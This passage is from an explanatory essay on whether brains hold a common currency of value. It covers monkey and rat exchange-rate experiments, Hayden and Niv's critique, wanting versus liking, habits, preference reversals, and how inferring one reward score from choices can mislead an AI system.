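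The researchers then recorded 156 neurons while the monkeys saw cues for the probability and amount of a coming reward but had no choice to make. Of these, 27 tracked probability, 39 tracked amount and only 10 tracked both. Averaged over the cells, responses to the safe reward and to a gamble the monkey liked equally did not differ significantly. Responses were higher for better gambles and lower for worse ones. Since the monkeys were not choosing, the signal cannot have been a by-product of a decision on that trial.

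In a separate choice task, the activity of 28 of 233 neurons varied with both the probability and the amount of reward when the first option appeared. For each of these neurons, Grabenhorst and colleagues estimated the probability at which it would respond equally to the two options, and compared it with the probability at which the monkey chose them equally often. The two probabilities were correlated in 16 of the 28 neurons. The average difference between them was only 0.008, but the standard deviation was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, so individual estimates were often far off. The experiment shows that some neurons' responses combine amount and probability much as the monkey's choices do, which a common currency requires. But all the rewards were juice, so it did not test whether these neurons represent juice and other goods on the same scale.

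### Disturbing the signals

The evidence that value signals affect choice comes mainly from electrical stimulation. In 2020, Ballesta and colleagues reported that currents of 25 microamperes or more in the orbitofrontal cortex biased monkeys' choices between juices. They interpreted this bias as a change in the values of the offers. At 125 microamperes, choices also became more erratic if the current was on during the second offer. But a current that strong can spread to nearby nerve fibres, so the disturbance might have occurred in another region.

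The team therefore used only 5 to 15 microamperes in the 2022 experiment. In 42 sessions the current was on during the second offer, and η fell while the exchange rate ρ stayed about the same. In 49 sessions the current was on during the first offer, and η did not change significantly. A monkey can value the first offer as soon as it appears but cannot compare the two until it sees the second, so the weak current seems to disrupt the comparison without altering the values. The monkeys made no more errors than usual and responded just as quickly, so they had probably not lost interest.

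The OFC therefore seems to help monkeys choose between juices, but it may not do so by valuing them on a single scale. Noise in a circuit that ranked the two juices directly, without assigning a value to either, would also make choices more erratic.

Nejime, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub*, studied how values lead to actions in another region, the ventral striatum. Their monkeys saw a picture that signaled between 0.12 and 0.42 ml of liquid and could either take it or wait for an unknown second picture. The activity of many of the 125 recorded neurons first reflected the picture's value and then, within the same presentation, whether the monkey would take it. Stimulating the region, or increasing its dopamine input, changed the monkeys' decisions. The results are consistent with the brain turning values into actions, but these monkeys too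 were comparing amounts of a single good.

### Hayden and Niv's case against

Hayden and Niv accept that the activity of many neurons correlates with value, and that the brain can probably calculate values when it has to, but they deny that it does so by default. They define value as the worth of a single item or outcome, in units that apply to any good and do not depend on the alternatives. This excludes signals that one option is better than another, and value functions, which sum future rewards. They acknowledge that some readers will find the definition too narrow, but they think it is what neuroeconomists mean by a common currency.

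Hayden and Niv begin by arguing that explaining choices by value is circular if researchers adjust the value to fit every choice. The same problem affects the search for value neurons. Suppose a neuron's firing perfectly matches value as inferred from choice. To tell whether the neuron encodes value or merely preference, a researcher would need a case in which the two differ. No such case exists if preference defines value, and if it doesn't, the researcher has no independent way to measure value. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem" because there is no outside reference point.

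Hayden and Niv propose two tests that might help separate value from preference. The first draws people's attention to an item, which can make them choose it more often but should not change what it is worth. A true value signal should therefore stay the same, but activity in the OFC changes. A defender of value could reply that attention does make the item worth more to the person, though this brings back the circularity. The second test checks whether values add. If two pictures each promise 0.1 ml of juice, showing them together should produce the same response as a single picture that promises 0.2 ml. In 2021 Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had tried this. Grabenhorst and colleagues' test is similar, but it used the monkeys' preferences as the standard, so it cannot separate value from preference either.

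Hayden and Niv also reinterpret the recordings from the OFC. Tremblay and Schultz (1999), who first reported value cells there, found that the response to a reward was low when the alternative was better and high when it was worse. Defenders of value attribute this to adaptation, in which a neuron adjusts its limited range of firing rates to the rewards on offer. They can also cite Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008), who found responses that stayed the same when the alternatives changed. Hayden and Niv answer that most studies find some dependence on the alternatives, and that a signal of relative preference is the simpler explanation. Such a signal would be the result of comparing the options, so it could not be an input to that comparison.

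Other neurons that seem to encode value may instead encode the identity of a reward. In a typical OFC experiment, some cells fire more as value rises, some fire less, and most show no relation to it. If a cell responds differently to each of three juices for reasons unrelated to value, its responses can fall in six orders. One matches the order of value and another reverses it, so a third of such cells would look like value cells by chance. Experiments with many goods would make these chance matches less likely.

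### Choosing without values

An animal may not need values to choose. With the priority heuristic, a person compares the options on one feature, picks one if it is clearly better, and otherwise moves on to the next feature. Hayden and Niv report that this rule reproduces many oddities in people's choices between gambles. In laboratory studies, people also tend to look up one feature for all the options before moving to the next, rather than adding up the features of one option at a time.

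A honeybee swarm can choose a good nest site without any bee working out a site's overall value. Possible sites differ in about twenty ways that matter to the swarm, but a scout usually checks only three or four of them, and not very accurately. Scouts that find a good site recruit others, and the swarm settles on whichever site attracts supporters fastest. Support for a site therefore correlates with its quality. Signals in a brain that chose this way would also correlate with value.

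Defenders of a common currency reply that such rules work only when the options share features. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) quote an objection to one of these rules, which picks the feature on which the options vary most. The critic argues that the rule fails when goods differ in kind, and that choices between such goods are "ubiquitous in the life of humans and other animals".

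Hayden and Niv respond to this objection with their own example. They say that someone choosing between an orange and a car knows at once which is better without calculating the value of either. A very thirsty person might take the orange, and a person who has to get somewhere needs the car. They argue that the person's immediate need settles the choice, and that most real choices are more like this one than like a choice between an apple and an orange.

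A value theorist can explain the example equally well. Thirst raises the value of the orange, a journey raises the value of the car, and the choice is quick because the values are so far apart. Separating the two accounts would require a different offer, such as a choice between an orange and a small chance of winning the car. At one in a billion, most people would probably take the orange, and at one in ten they would take the chance. If an orange is worth 50 cents to someone and the car $20,000, and small risks do not bother her, she should switch at about one in 40,000. A rule that put the most urgent need first would not produce a switch at any particular odds. If her switching points for oranges, cars and theatre tickets were all consistent with one another, as the rats' exchange rates were, that would be evidence for a single scale. But few people have thought about such odds, and their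 answers might well be inconsistent.

The example therefore supports only the weaker of Hayden and Niv's claims, that people often don't need to calculate values. Their supermarket example is better evidence against a single scale. Shoppers can spend a long time deciding which brand of tuna is better value, although their time is worth far more than the few cents they might save. This mistake would be strange if the brain routinely converted time and money into the same units.

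### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv's alternative comes from reinforcement learning. In an actor-critic algorithm, the critic learns how well things usually go in a situation and uses this to calculate prediction errors. The actor makes an action more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one. Suppose four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes the third action, which gives the most juice available. But its tendency toward the equally good fourth action is 0, the same as toward the worst action, so nobody could work out the number of drops from these tendencies.

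An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015) suggests that people learn somewhat like this. Participants learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two other options lost less often. When they then chose between the worse winning option and the better losing option, they tended to pick the losing one, even though it was worth less.

A made-up example shows how policy learning could produce this result. Suppose one winning option gains 1 point on 75% of trials and the other on 25%, while one losing option loses 1 point on 25% of trials and the other on 75%. The worse winning option averages 0.25 points, which is 0.25 below its pair's average of 0.5, and the better losing option averages −0.25, which is 0.25 above its pair's average of −0.5. An actor trained on these prediction errors would learn to avoid the worse winning option and favour the better losing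 one.

One possible reply is that the brain stores values relative to their context. Hayden and Niv accept that such models can explain some related effects of context on choice. But a relative value is no longer a common currency, because the same number stands for a gain in one context and a loss in another. Padoa-Schioppa replies differently. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) quotes him as saying that values in economic choice and values in learning theory "have nothing to do with one another". His monkeys already know the juices and are no longer learning when they choose, so he sees no reason to explain their choices with a theory of learning.

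Policy learning also still needs some common scale. If food, water and effort all train the same actor, the critic must express them in the same units to calculate a single error. Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement learning presupposes a common currency for rewards in this sense, though they add that these rewards need not be as consistent as economic values. So the two sides may disagree mainly about whether the brain uses common units to choose or only to learn.

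### What happens without the orbitofrontal cortex

If the OFC held the scale, an animal should lose its exchange rates when its OFC is silenced. A rat that normally wanted three grain pellets for each banana pellet might start to treat them as equal. Gardner and colleagues tested this in their six rats by silencing the medial OFC with light during half of the trials, from before the offers appeared until the rat chose. Across 50 pairs of sessions, the average exchange rate was 1.649 without the light and 1.65 with it, and the researchers could have detected a change of about a tenth. The rats' choices were no more erratic, and their exchange rates still multiplied correctly. The light did affect behavior in another task, making the rats give up sooner when each pellet took more lever presses than the last. The same laboratory had earlier silenced the lateral OFC, again with no effect on these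 choices.

Padoa-Schioppa's group got a different result in mice. When they silenced the OFC, the mice chose more erratically and fell back on habits such as licking on the same side or repeating the last choice. Differences in species, method or amount of training may explain the conflict. Gardner and colleagues suspect that several circuits can support a familiar choice, and that the OFC becomes necessary when an animal has to work out the value of something new. Their result is evidence against the idea that the brain calculates all value in a single place. It does not rule out a scale that several regions share, but such a scale would be hard to find.

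Barack contrasts the value theory of the OFC with a rival theory that the region represents a map of the task. He illustrates the map with a pedestrian on the south side of a street. If she crosses, she reaches the north side with a probability of 0.6 and ends up in hospital with a probability of 0.4. If she waits, she stays where she is. The map consists of these situations and the probabilities of moving between them. It can also include how good each situation is, but value is only one of several things it represents.

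The map theory explains some findings that the value theory has trouble explaining. Activity in OFC neurons reflects which rule is currently in force, even though a rule is not a value. Animals with OFC damage can still learn which objects bring food, but after eating their fill of a favourite food, they keep choosing the object that stands for it, as though they could not update that part of the map. Value theorists have responded by distinguishing between updating a value and retrieving it. The map theory has trouble with another finding, that monkeys with extensive OFC damage performed normally in a task that required them to keep track of an unmarked strategy. Knudsen and Wallis propose a compromise in which the OFC sets or updates the values of places on a map that is held in other regions.

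### Options that share no scale

Walasek and Brown argue that people have no single scale of value for many everyday choices. They imagine a university choosing between two job candidates. Candidate A has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. Candidate B has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. Walasek and Brown deny that any further quantity, such as "academic quality", determines whether A's 22-point lead in h-index outweighs B's 3-point lead in teaching. They call research and teaching "covering values", meaning standards that allow comparison in a particular context. People can compare options on one covering value at a time, but they have no common scale for comparing the covering values themselves.

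Someone who has to consider several covering values at once can still count how many each option wins. This leads to trouble, as Walasek and Brown show with three apartments, where 1 is the best rank:

| | Location | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Apartment 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Apartment 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Apartment 1 beats Apartment 2 on location and size, Apartment 2 beats Apartment 3 on location and rent, and Apartment 3 beats Apartment 1 on rent and size. The choices go in a circle, as votes can in an election with three candidates. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can avoid every such problem while meeting a few reasonable conditions. Walasek and Brown think this helps explain why people's preferences sometimes reverse when the context changes.

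The psychologist Jonathan Baron thinks philosophers and psychologists exaggerate the difficulty. He imagines a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, whose treatment would raise her risk of miscarriage by 0.00001. She would accept it without hesitation, so in his view she can weigh the two harms against each other. Walasek and Brown reply that she might simply be following a rule that puts one value first. Changing the numbers would help to decide between these explanations. A woman who always put her own survival first would accept the treatment even if the added risk were 0.5, and one who always put the pregnancy first would refuse it even at 0.00001. Many people would probably accept at 0.00001, refuse at 0.5 and hesitate somewhere between, as the continuity axiom requires. But they might hesitate over a wide range of risks, and the exact point at which they switched might depend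 on how the doctor put the question.

Walasek and Brown also argue that the brain scans don't refute their view, because activity that tracks how well an option satisfies one covering value would correlate with choice whenever that value was the relevant one. The two sides are also largely discussing different choices. The best neural evidence for a single scale comes from choices involving amounts of juice, pellets and gambles, while Walasek and Brown write about jobs and apartments and set gambles aside as untypical of everyday life. The brain could have precise exchange rates between juices without having any between careers.

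### Fitting one reward function to a person

An AI system that learns from human comparisons usually gives each option a single score, as in the reward models described earlier. If a person's choices are consistent, this can work even if her brain doesn't use a single scale, because the scores only have to predict her choices. For goods like the rats' pellets, one score per option would summarize preferences well.

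Inferring scores from choices can mislead an AI when no scale produced the choices. Suppose someone always chooses between the three apartments by counting wins, and an AI sees each pair equally often. No set of scores can reproduce these circular choices. The best fit gives all three apartments the same score, so the AI predicts each choice at 50%, although the person always chooses the same way from a given pair. An actor-critic learner would mislead the AI differently. It always takes the third action and never the equally good fourth, so the AI would conclude that the third is much better and might use extra resources to provide it.

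A single score can also imply exchange rates that nobody holds. Suppose the university hires for research in some years and for teaching in others, so it picks candidate A half the time and candidate B the other half. An AI that scored candidates by a weighted sum of the two measures would infer that 22 points of h-index are worth 3 points of teaching, or about 7.3 to 1. If a third candidate then applied with an h-index of 52 and a teaching score of 6, the AI would rank her first. The university would never have chosen her, because it would take A in a research year and B in a teaching year. She might still be an excellent compromise, but the AI would have no evidence that the university thought so. The AI would predict the university's choices better if its designers told it which kind of year it was. But in a year when both research and teaching mattered, the university would still have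 to decide how to weigh them.

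## Wanting, liking and habit

The rats and monkeys in the exchange-rate experiments showed what they valued by choosing it. Since 1989, Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues have argued that pursuing a reward and enjoying it depend on partly separate brain systems. An animal therefore may not always enjoy what it chooses, though it probably often does.

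They use "wanting", or incentive salience, for the pull that a reward or its cue has at a given moment. A cue with this pull catches an animal's attention, draws the animal closer and makes it work harder. "Liking", or hedonic impact, is the pleasure reaction when the reward arrives. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes their explanation that they use the quotation marks because wanting in this sense need not involve a conscious goal. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for saline and another for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. The users thought both buttons delivered saline and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

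### Pleasure without dopamine

Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces, and Berridge's group uses these reactions to measure liking. They run a solution into a rat's mouth through a tube, film its face from below and score the video frame by frame. Tongue protrusions and paw licks count as liking, while gapes, head shakes and chin rubs count as disgust. Because the rat doesn't have to do anything to get the solution, the score doesn't depend on its willingness to work.

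In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure, and so did Berridge. He expected rats to show less liking for sugar after a drug blocked their dopamine receptors, but their reactions did not change. His group then used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they reacted normally to sugar in the mouth. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste after aversion training.

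Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded that dopamine is responsible for incentive salience, but not for pleasure or for learning about rewards. Their claim about learning now looks too strong, given the blocking experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, but their claim about pleasure has held up better. Stimulating dopamine can make rats pursue food more eagerly without increasing their liking reactions to it. Suppressing dopamine in people lowers their ratings of how much they want food and drugs, but not of how much they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are apathetic about getting them.

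### Small sites that amplify pleasure

Drugs that act on opioid receptors can increase liking, but only at a few small sites, which Berridge's group calls hedonic hotspots. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes a hotspot of about one cubic millimetre in the medial shell, a part of the rat's nucleus accumbens. Injecting an opioid drug there tripled the rats' liking reactions to sugar, but injecting it further back in the shell reduced them. Injections anywhere in the shell made rats eat two to eight times as much as usual, so at the back of the shell the drug made rats eat more while making sugar less pleasant to them.

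In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) found another hotspot in a neighbouring region that receives signals about smell. In 13 rats, an opioid drug raised liking reactions to a weak sugar solution to 173% of their usual number, and two drugs that act on other receptors raised them to 183% and 198%. The rats did not make these faces before the sugar arrived, so the drugs seem to intensify a pleasure rather than create one. At a site further to the side, the opioid drug cut liking reactions to 61%, but this evidence is weaker because an overall test of the drugs there found no significant effect.

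The experiments do not show that ordinary pleasure depends on opioids at any one hotspot. In *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced “Liking” in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals*, Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler (2018) blocked opioid receptors in the accumbens hotspot of rats. This stopped a cannabis-like chemical from increasing liking, but the block alone did not change how much the rats enjoyed sugar.

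Much of this evidence comes from the face and paw movements of rats, which seem to track how good a taste is for the rat at that moment. Murata and Berridge write that sweet tastes typically elicit rhythmic tongue protrusions "reflexively", but the reactions are not fixed responses to a chemical, since a rat will gape at a sweet taste that it has learned to dislike. Even so, they cannot show whether the rat feels anything. They also cover only tastes, and the pleasures of company or music may work differently. Human ratings help to confirm the claim about dopamine, but they help less with the hotspots, which researchers map by injecting drugs into the brain.

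Rolls makes a different objection. He accepts that changes in dopamine can alter wanting without altering liking, but he thinks this is unusual and happens mostly when drugs or experimenters interfere with the dopamine system. Normally, he argues, hunger makes food taste better, and the better taste makes the animal work for it. If he is right, people's choices are a fair guide to what they enjoy in much of ordinary life, but a poor one when something has disturbed their dopamine.

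### A cue for something disgusting

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, tested whether an animal could want something it had only ever disliked. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson who helped develop the theory of addiction.) They taught 12 rats that when a certain metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, they would get a squirt of salt solution in the mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever predicted sugar and a third predicted nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

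After at least 50 pairings of the lever with salt, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of severe salt deficiency, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day the salt lever appeared without salt. The rats approached it the first time they saw it that day, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour toward the other two levers did not change. Once the rats' salt levels had recovered, the lever lost most of its appeal, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

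A stored value cannot explain the rats' first approach to the lever. Suppose each squirt of salt was worth −1 and the lever's learned value had settled at −1. The injections changed the rats' bodies but not this value, because the temporal-difference rule corrects a value only after new experience. The rats should therefore have backed away when the lever reappeared. If salt was now worth +1, the first taste would have produced an error of 1 − (−1) = 2, which at a learning rate of 0.5 would have raised the lever's value only to 0. A second taste would have been needed to make it positive, but the rats approached before the first. They also could not have stored a separate value for times of salt deficiency, because they had never been short of salt.

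Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) proposed a different calculation in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. A simplified version is:

wanting = r + log κ + γV(next)

Here r is the value learned from past experience, κ is a factor set by the animal's present state, and the last term covers discounted later rewards. When nothing has changed since training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so wanting follows the learned value. If r is −1 and there are no later rewards, a κ of about 7.4 adds 2 and raises wanting from −1 to +1.

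But if κ applied to every cue, the sugar lever and the blank lever would have become more attractive too, so the rats must have remembered which lever meant salt. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) therefore argue that the brain stores which outcome a cue predicts as well as how good or bad that outcome was. It can then work out the cue's current value by combining that memory with the body's needs.

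The experiment separates wanting from past liking, but not from present liking. More than 80% of the rats also made liking faces near the end of the lever's appearances, before they had tasted salt in their new state. When they received the solution later that day, they showed 40 times as many liking reactions to it as on any previous day. This fits Rolls's view that a bodily need normally changes wanting and liking together.

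The body's needs also affect the dopamine response to salt itself. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, dopamine neurons in rats were less active than normal when the animals tasted salt. After the rats were depleted of salt, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar had. The reward r in the learning rule therefore depends on the animal's state as well as the taste.

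### Pavlovian responses, habits and goals

The rats gained nothing by nibbling the metal lever, which was not salty and had never delivered salt when pressed. Psychologists call such behaviour Pavlovian, meaning that a cue that predicts something good or bad triggers approach or retreat, whether or not the response affects what happens next. In a habit, a situation triggers an action that has been rewarded there before. In a goal-directed action, the animal acts because it predicts that the action will bring about an outcome it wants now.

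Pavlovian responses, goals and habits can all lead a smoker to a cigarette. If the sight of the packet draws her hand toward it, the response is Pavlovian. If she tries another shop because the usual one is closed, she is pursuing a goal. To illustrate habit, Robinson and Berridge retell a story about a man who told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking, and the visitor pointed out that he was smoking at that moment.

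Researchers use a devaluation test to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. They first train a rat to press a lever for a particular food. Then, away from the lever, they make the food less valuable, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. They then return the rat to the lever and count its presses. The lever delivers no food during this test, so the rat cannot learn there that pressing earns a food it now values less. If the rat presses less than before, it must have taken the food's new value into account, so its action was goal-directed. If it presses as much as before, researchers usually call the action a habit. Rats tend to shift from goal-directed pressing to habit after long training.

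Persistence does not prove that an action is a habit. Robinson and Berridge point out that the test defines habits only by what they lack, and that very strong wanting could also keep an animal pressing. Dayan and Berridge suggest that an animal's memory of the reward may instead become vague after long training. An animal that had become ill after eating watermelon might keep working because it remembered only that the lever brought something juicy and pleasant. It would still be pursuing a goal, but would remember the goal too vaguely to notice that it had lost its value.

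Goal-directed choice can also be slow to adjust. In some earlier experiments, newly salt-deprived rats had to taste salt in that state before they would choose actions that had once earned it. Dayan and Berridge suggest that goal-directed choice may rely on memories of how good an outcome was, and these rats remembered salt only as unpleasant. The Pavlovian response to the lever did not depend on such memories and changed at once.

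### When wanting outgrows liking in people

Some of the clearest human evidence comes from the treatment of Parkinson's disease. Without medication, patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. But many take dopamine agonists, which directly stimulate dopamine receptors, and Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate that up to 45% of patients on these drugs may feel strong new urges. These urges can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or pursuit of sex, though the estimate includes people whose urges never become compulsions.

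Other patients crave L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and take much more than their doctors prescribed. Some visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. These patients do not necessarily like the medicine more than other patients. In one brain-imaging study, the amount of dopamine that L-dopa released correlated with how compulsively they wanted it, but not with how much they liked it.

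Robinson and Berridge explain drug addiction in a similar way. In vulnerable people, repeated use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its cues, and this sensitivity can last for years after the person stops. Craving depends on cues as well as the time since the last dose. For example, flight attendants who smoke typically do not crave cigarettes during a long flight, when they cannot smoke, but begin to crave them as landing approaches.

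The theory requires only that wanting grow more than liking, although it is often summarised as "wanting without liking". In a ten-year study, drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Researchers produced a more extreme case in rats by stimulating the amygdala whenever a rat came near a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. The rats kept returning to touch the rod and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the stimulation had not made the shocks pleasant. Robinson and Berridge think a few people with addictions may likewise want something that gives them no pleasure.

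Uncertainty can increase wanting even without a drug. Rats approach a cue more eagerly when it brings a reward only half the time than when it always does, although they get half as much reward on average. This may help explain the attraction of gambling. It also means that how eagerly an animal pursues a reward can be misleading even about how much reward it expects.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

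The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues divided utility into four kinds, which helps describe these cases. Predicted utility is how good a person expects an outcome to be. Decision utility is the weight the outcome carries when she chooses. Experienced utility is how good it is at the time, and remembered utility is how good it seems afterwards. Berridge and Aldridge treat incentive salience as a form of decision utility. They argue that a cue can trigger a craving by raising decision utility specifically.

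Suppose a smoker correctly predicts that she would enjoy a cigarette 3 out of 10 and a walk with her grandchildren 7 out of 10 (the scores are invented). She then sees the packet, which raises the cigarette's decision utility to 8, while the walk's stays at 7. She will probably smoke. An observer who inferred her values from her choices would rank the cigarette above the walk. Watching her make the same choice a hundred times would improve the observer's estimate of the cigarette's decision utility, but would not show how much she enjoys smoking it.

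Asking her to rate her pleasure would reveal the 3, but not whether she approved of smoking. Another smoker might rate the pleasure of every cigarette a 9, want each one just as much, and still intend to quit for his health. His wanting and liking agree, but both conflict with what he thinks he should do. An observer could learn this only by asking him or by noticing that he had thrown away his lighter.

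## Whether preferences are stored or constructed

Asking the second smoker whether he approves of his smoking reveals his view only if he already has one. He may have decided years ago that he ought to quit, in which case he only has to recall his answer. But he may never have thought about what he would pay for a month without cravings, and the figure he names could depend on how someone asks.

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) uses a joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of preferences. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, people have values in the way that they have a body temperature, and report them with some error. The second calls pitches as they are, which corresponds to people knowing their values as directly as they know the multiplication table. The third says that "they ain't nothing till I call them", which corresponds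 to people working out a preference only when someone asks for it. Slovic, a psychologist who helped discover much of the evidence, thinks the third view is often right.

### Three meanings of "constructed"

*Values and preferences* (Warren, McGraw and Van Boven, 2010) argues that whether people construct their preferences depends on what "construct" means. If it means that preferences change with context, Warren and colleagues think all preferences are constructed, because context affects nearly every part of judgement and choice. If it means that people calculate a preference while they are choosing, they think this happens for many preferences, but to different degrees, depending on people's goals, experience and cognitive limits. A stronger claim is that people have no preference until they are asked.

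Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. Most people have to calculate 17 × 24, but the answer was 408 before they calculated it, and it doesn't depend on how the question is asked. Someone could likewise calculate what to have for lunch from settled tastes. A preference can also change with context without any calculation, as when a man always wants coffee in the morning and wine with dinner. And a woman who has never tasted a mango or a papaya may have no preference between them, yet after a bite of each, she might prefer the same one no matter who served them or in what order.

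### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

If people had a stored ranking of two bets, they should rank them the same way whether they choose between them or price each one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic designed pairs of bets to test this. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets' average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94.

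In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose from six such pairs. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. The students were not indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, and their ratings were just as high for the choices that their prices later contradicted.

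Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, but not far enough. The students' prices for the long shots were on average $3.56 above what the bets would pay, while their prices for the safe bets were slightly too low. People choosing between two bets have no such starting number. In a second experiment, of the two amounts at stake, only the possible win affected people's prices and only the possible loss affected their choices.

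These bets were imaginary, so the two psychologists repeated the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the bets and visitors played with their own money (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). The 44 players who finished included seven casino dealers and a mathematician. They chose the safe bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they later priced the long shot higher. When they chose the long shot, they later priced the safe bet higher only 10% of the time.

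The players also faced bets that would lose money on average, made by swapping the wins and losses of the good bets. They could pay the dealer to take such a bet, and for the long shots they offered too much to escape the large possible loss. If they had simply liked to gamble, or hoped to gain by asking for too much, they would have priced the bad long shots generously too. Of the 112 times they chose the bad long shot over its safer partner, they priced the safer one higher 85 times.

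Anyone with such preferences could lose money just by trading bets. A player might prefer the safe bet but value it at $4 and the long shot at $7. A dealer could sell her the long shot for $7, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $4. She would be $3 poorer and have neither bet, and the dealer could start again. Slovic reports that some people stuck to their prices and choices even though this made them "money pumps".

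The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results as applied to economics. According to Slovic, they listed thirteen possible criticisms and flaws and designed new experiments to address them. The reversals persisted, even when other economists raised the stakes or put the money on the desk in front of the participants. Researchers eliminated them in the 1990s, in markets where people traded repeatedly, received feedback and lost a lot of money when their choices were inconsistent.

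A reversal could mean that people's preferences are circular, or that pricing and choosing bring out different preferences. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman distinguished the two by checking whether people would rather have a bet or the price they had put on it. Only about 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences. In nearly two thirds, people had overpriced the long shot, meaning they preferred the price to the bet. Reversals also fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a week's pass to the cinema instead of money. This suggests that people pay more attention to amounts of money when they have to answer with one.

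Preferences therefore depend on how people express them, and people probably work out the price of a bet when someone asks for it. But a student might still have had a fixed ranking beforehand and distorted it either when she named a price or when she chose. "Overpricing" means only that the price and the choice disagree, so it doesn't show which is right.

### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

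Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, provide better evidence that some values do not exist until people state them. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. A random draw decided which of the two answers could lead to a real purchase, so careless answers could be expensive.

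The digits were unrelated to the products but strongly affected the bids. Students whose numbers were in the highest fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of all the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness.

They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, not a single figure. For example, a student might be willing to pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine, and between $10 and $50 for the better one. If her number ends in 25, the price she is asked about falls within both ranges, so she could answer either way. But if she says she would buy the ordinary wine for $25, she then has to price it at $25 or more, and the better one higher still. Her later answers will be consistent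 with one another because she remembers the first.

The students might have thought that the digits held a clue about the products, or been unsure how much they would enjoy them. The researchers therefore used something people could fully experience before pricing it, a shrill 30-second noise. They played it to 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked whether they would hear it again, for 10 cents in one group and 50 cents in another. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60, and the gap did not shrink over nine rounds. Across all conditions, people asked for 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute, so their prices rose with the length of the noise, as an economist would expect.

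In another experiment, participants heard three different noises, each after a new starting price. One group saw starting prices of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other saw them in reverse order. For the last noise, the group that had begun at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and the group that had begun at 90 asked for 63, even though the first group had just seen the higher price. The first starting price affected their answers more than the most recent one, although it had come with a different noise.

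The effect of arbitrary numbers may be smaller than these experiments suggest. When other researchers repeated the experiment with the single noise, the two groups' prices differed by about 29%, roughly half the original difference. Data Colada, a blog about the reliability of research, argues that this was not a failed replication. In Amsterdam, 316 people rolled a die for a starting price for a bottle of wine, so that nobody could mistake the number for information about the wine's value. The number had no detectable effect on the price at which they would sell the bottle. People who have often bought wine may have a narrower range of acceptable prices for it than for noise.

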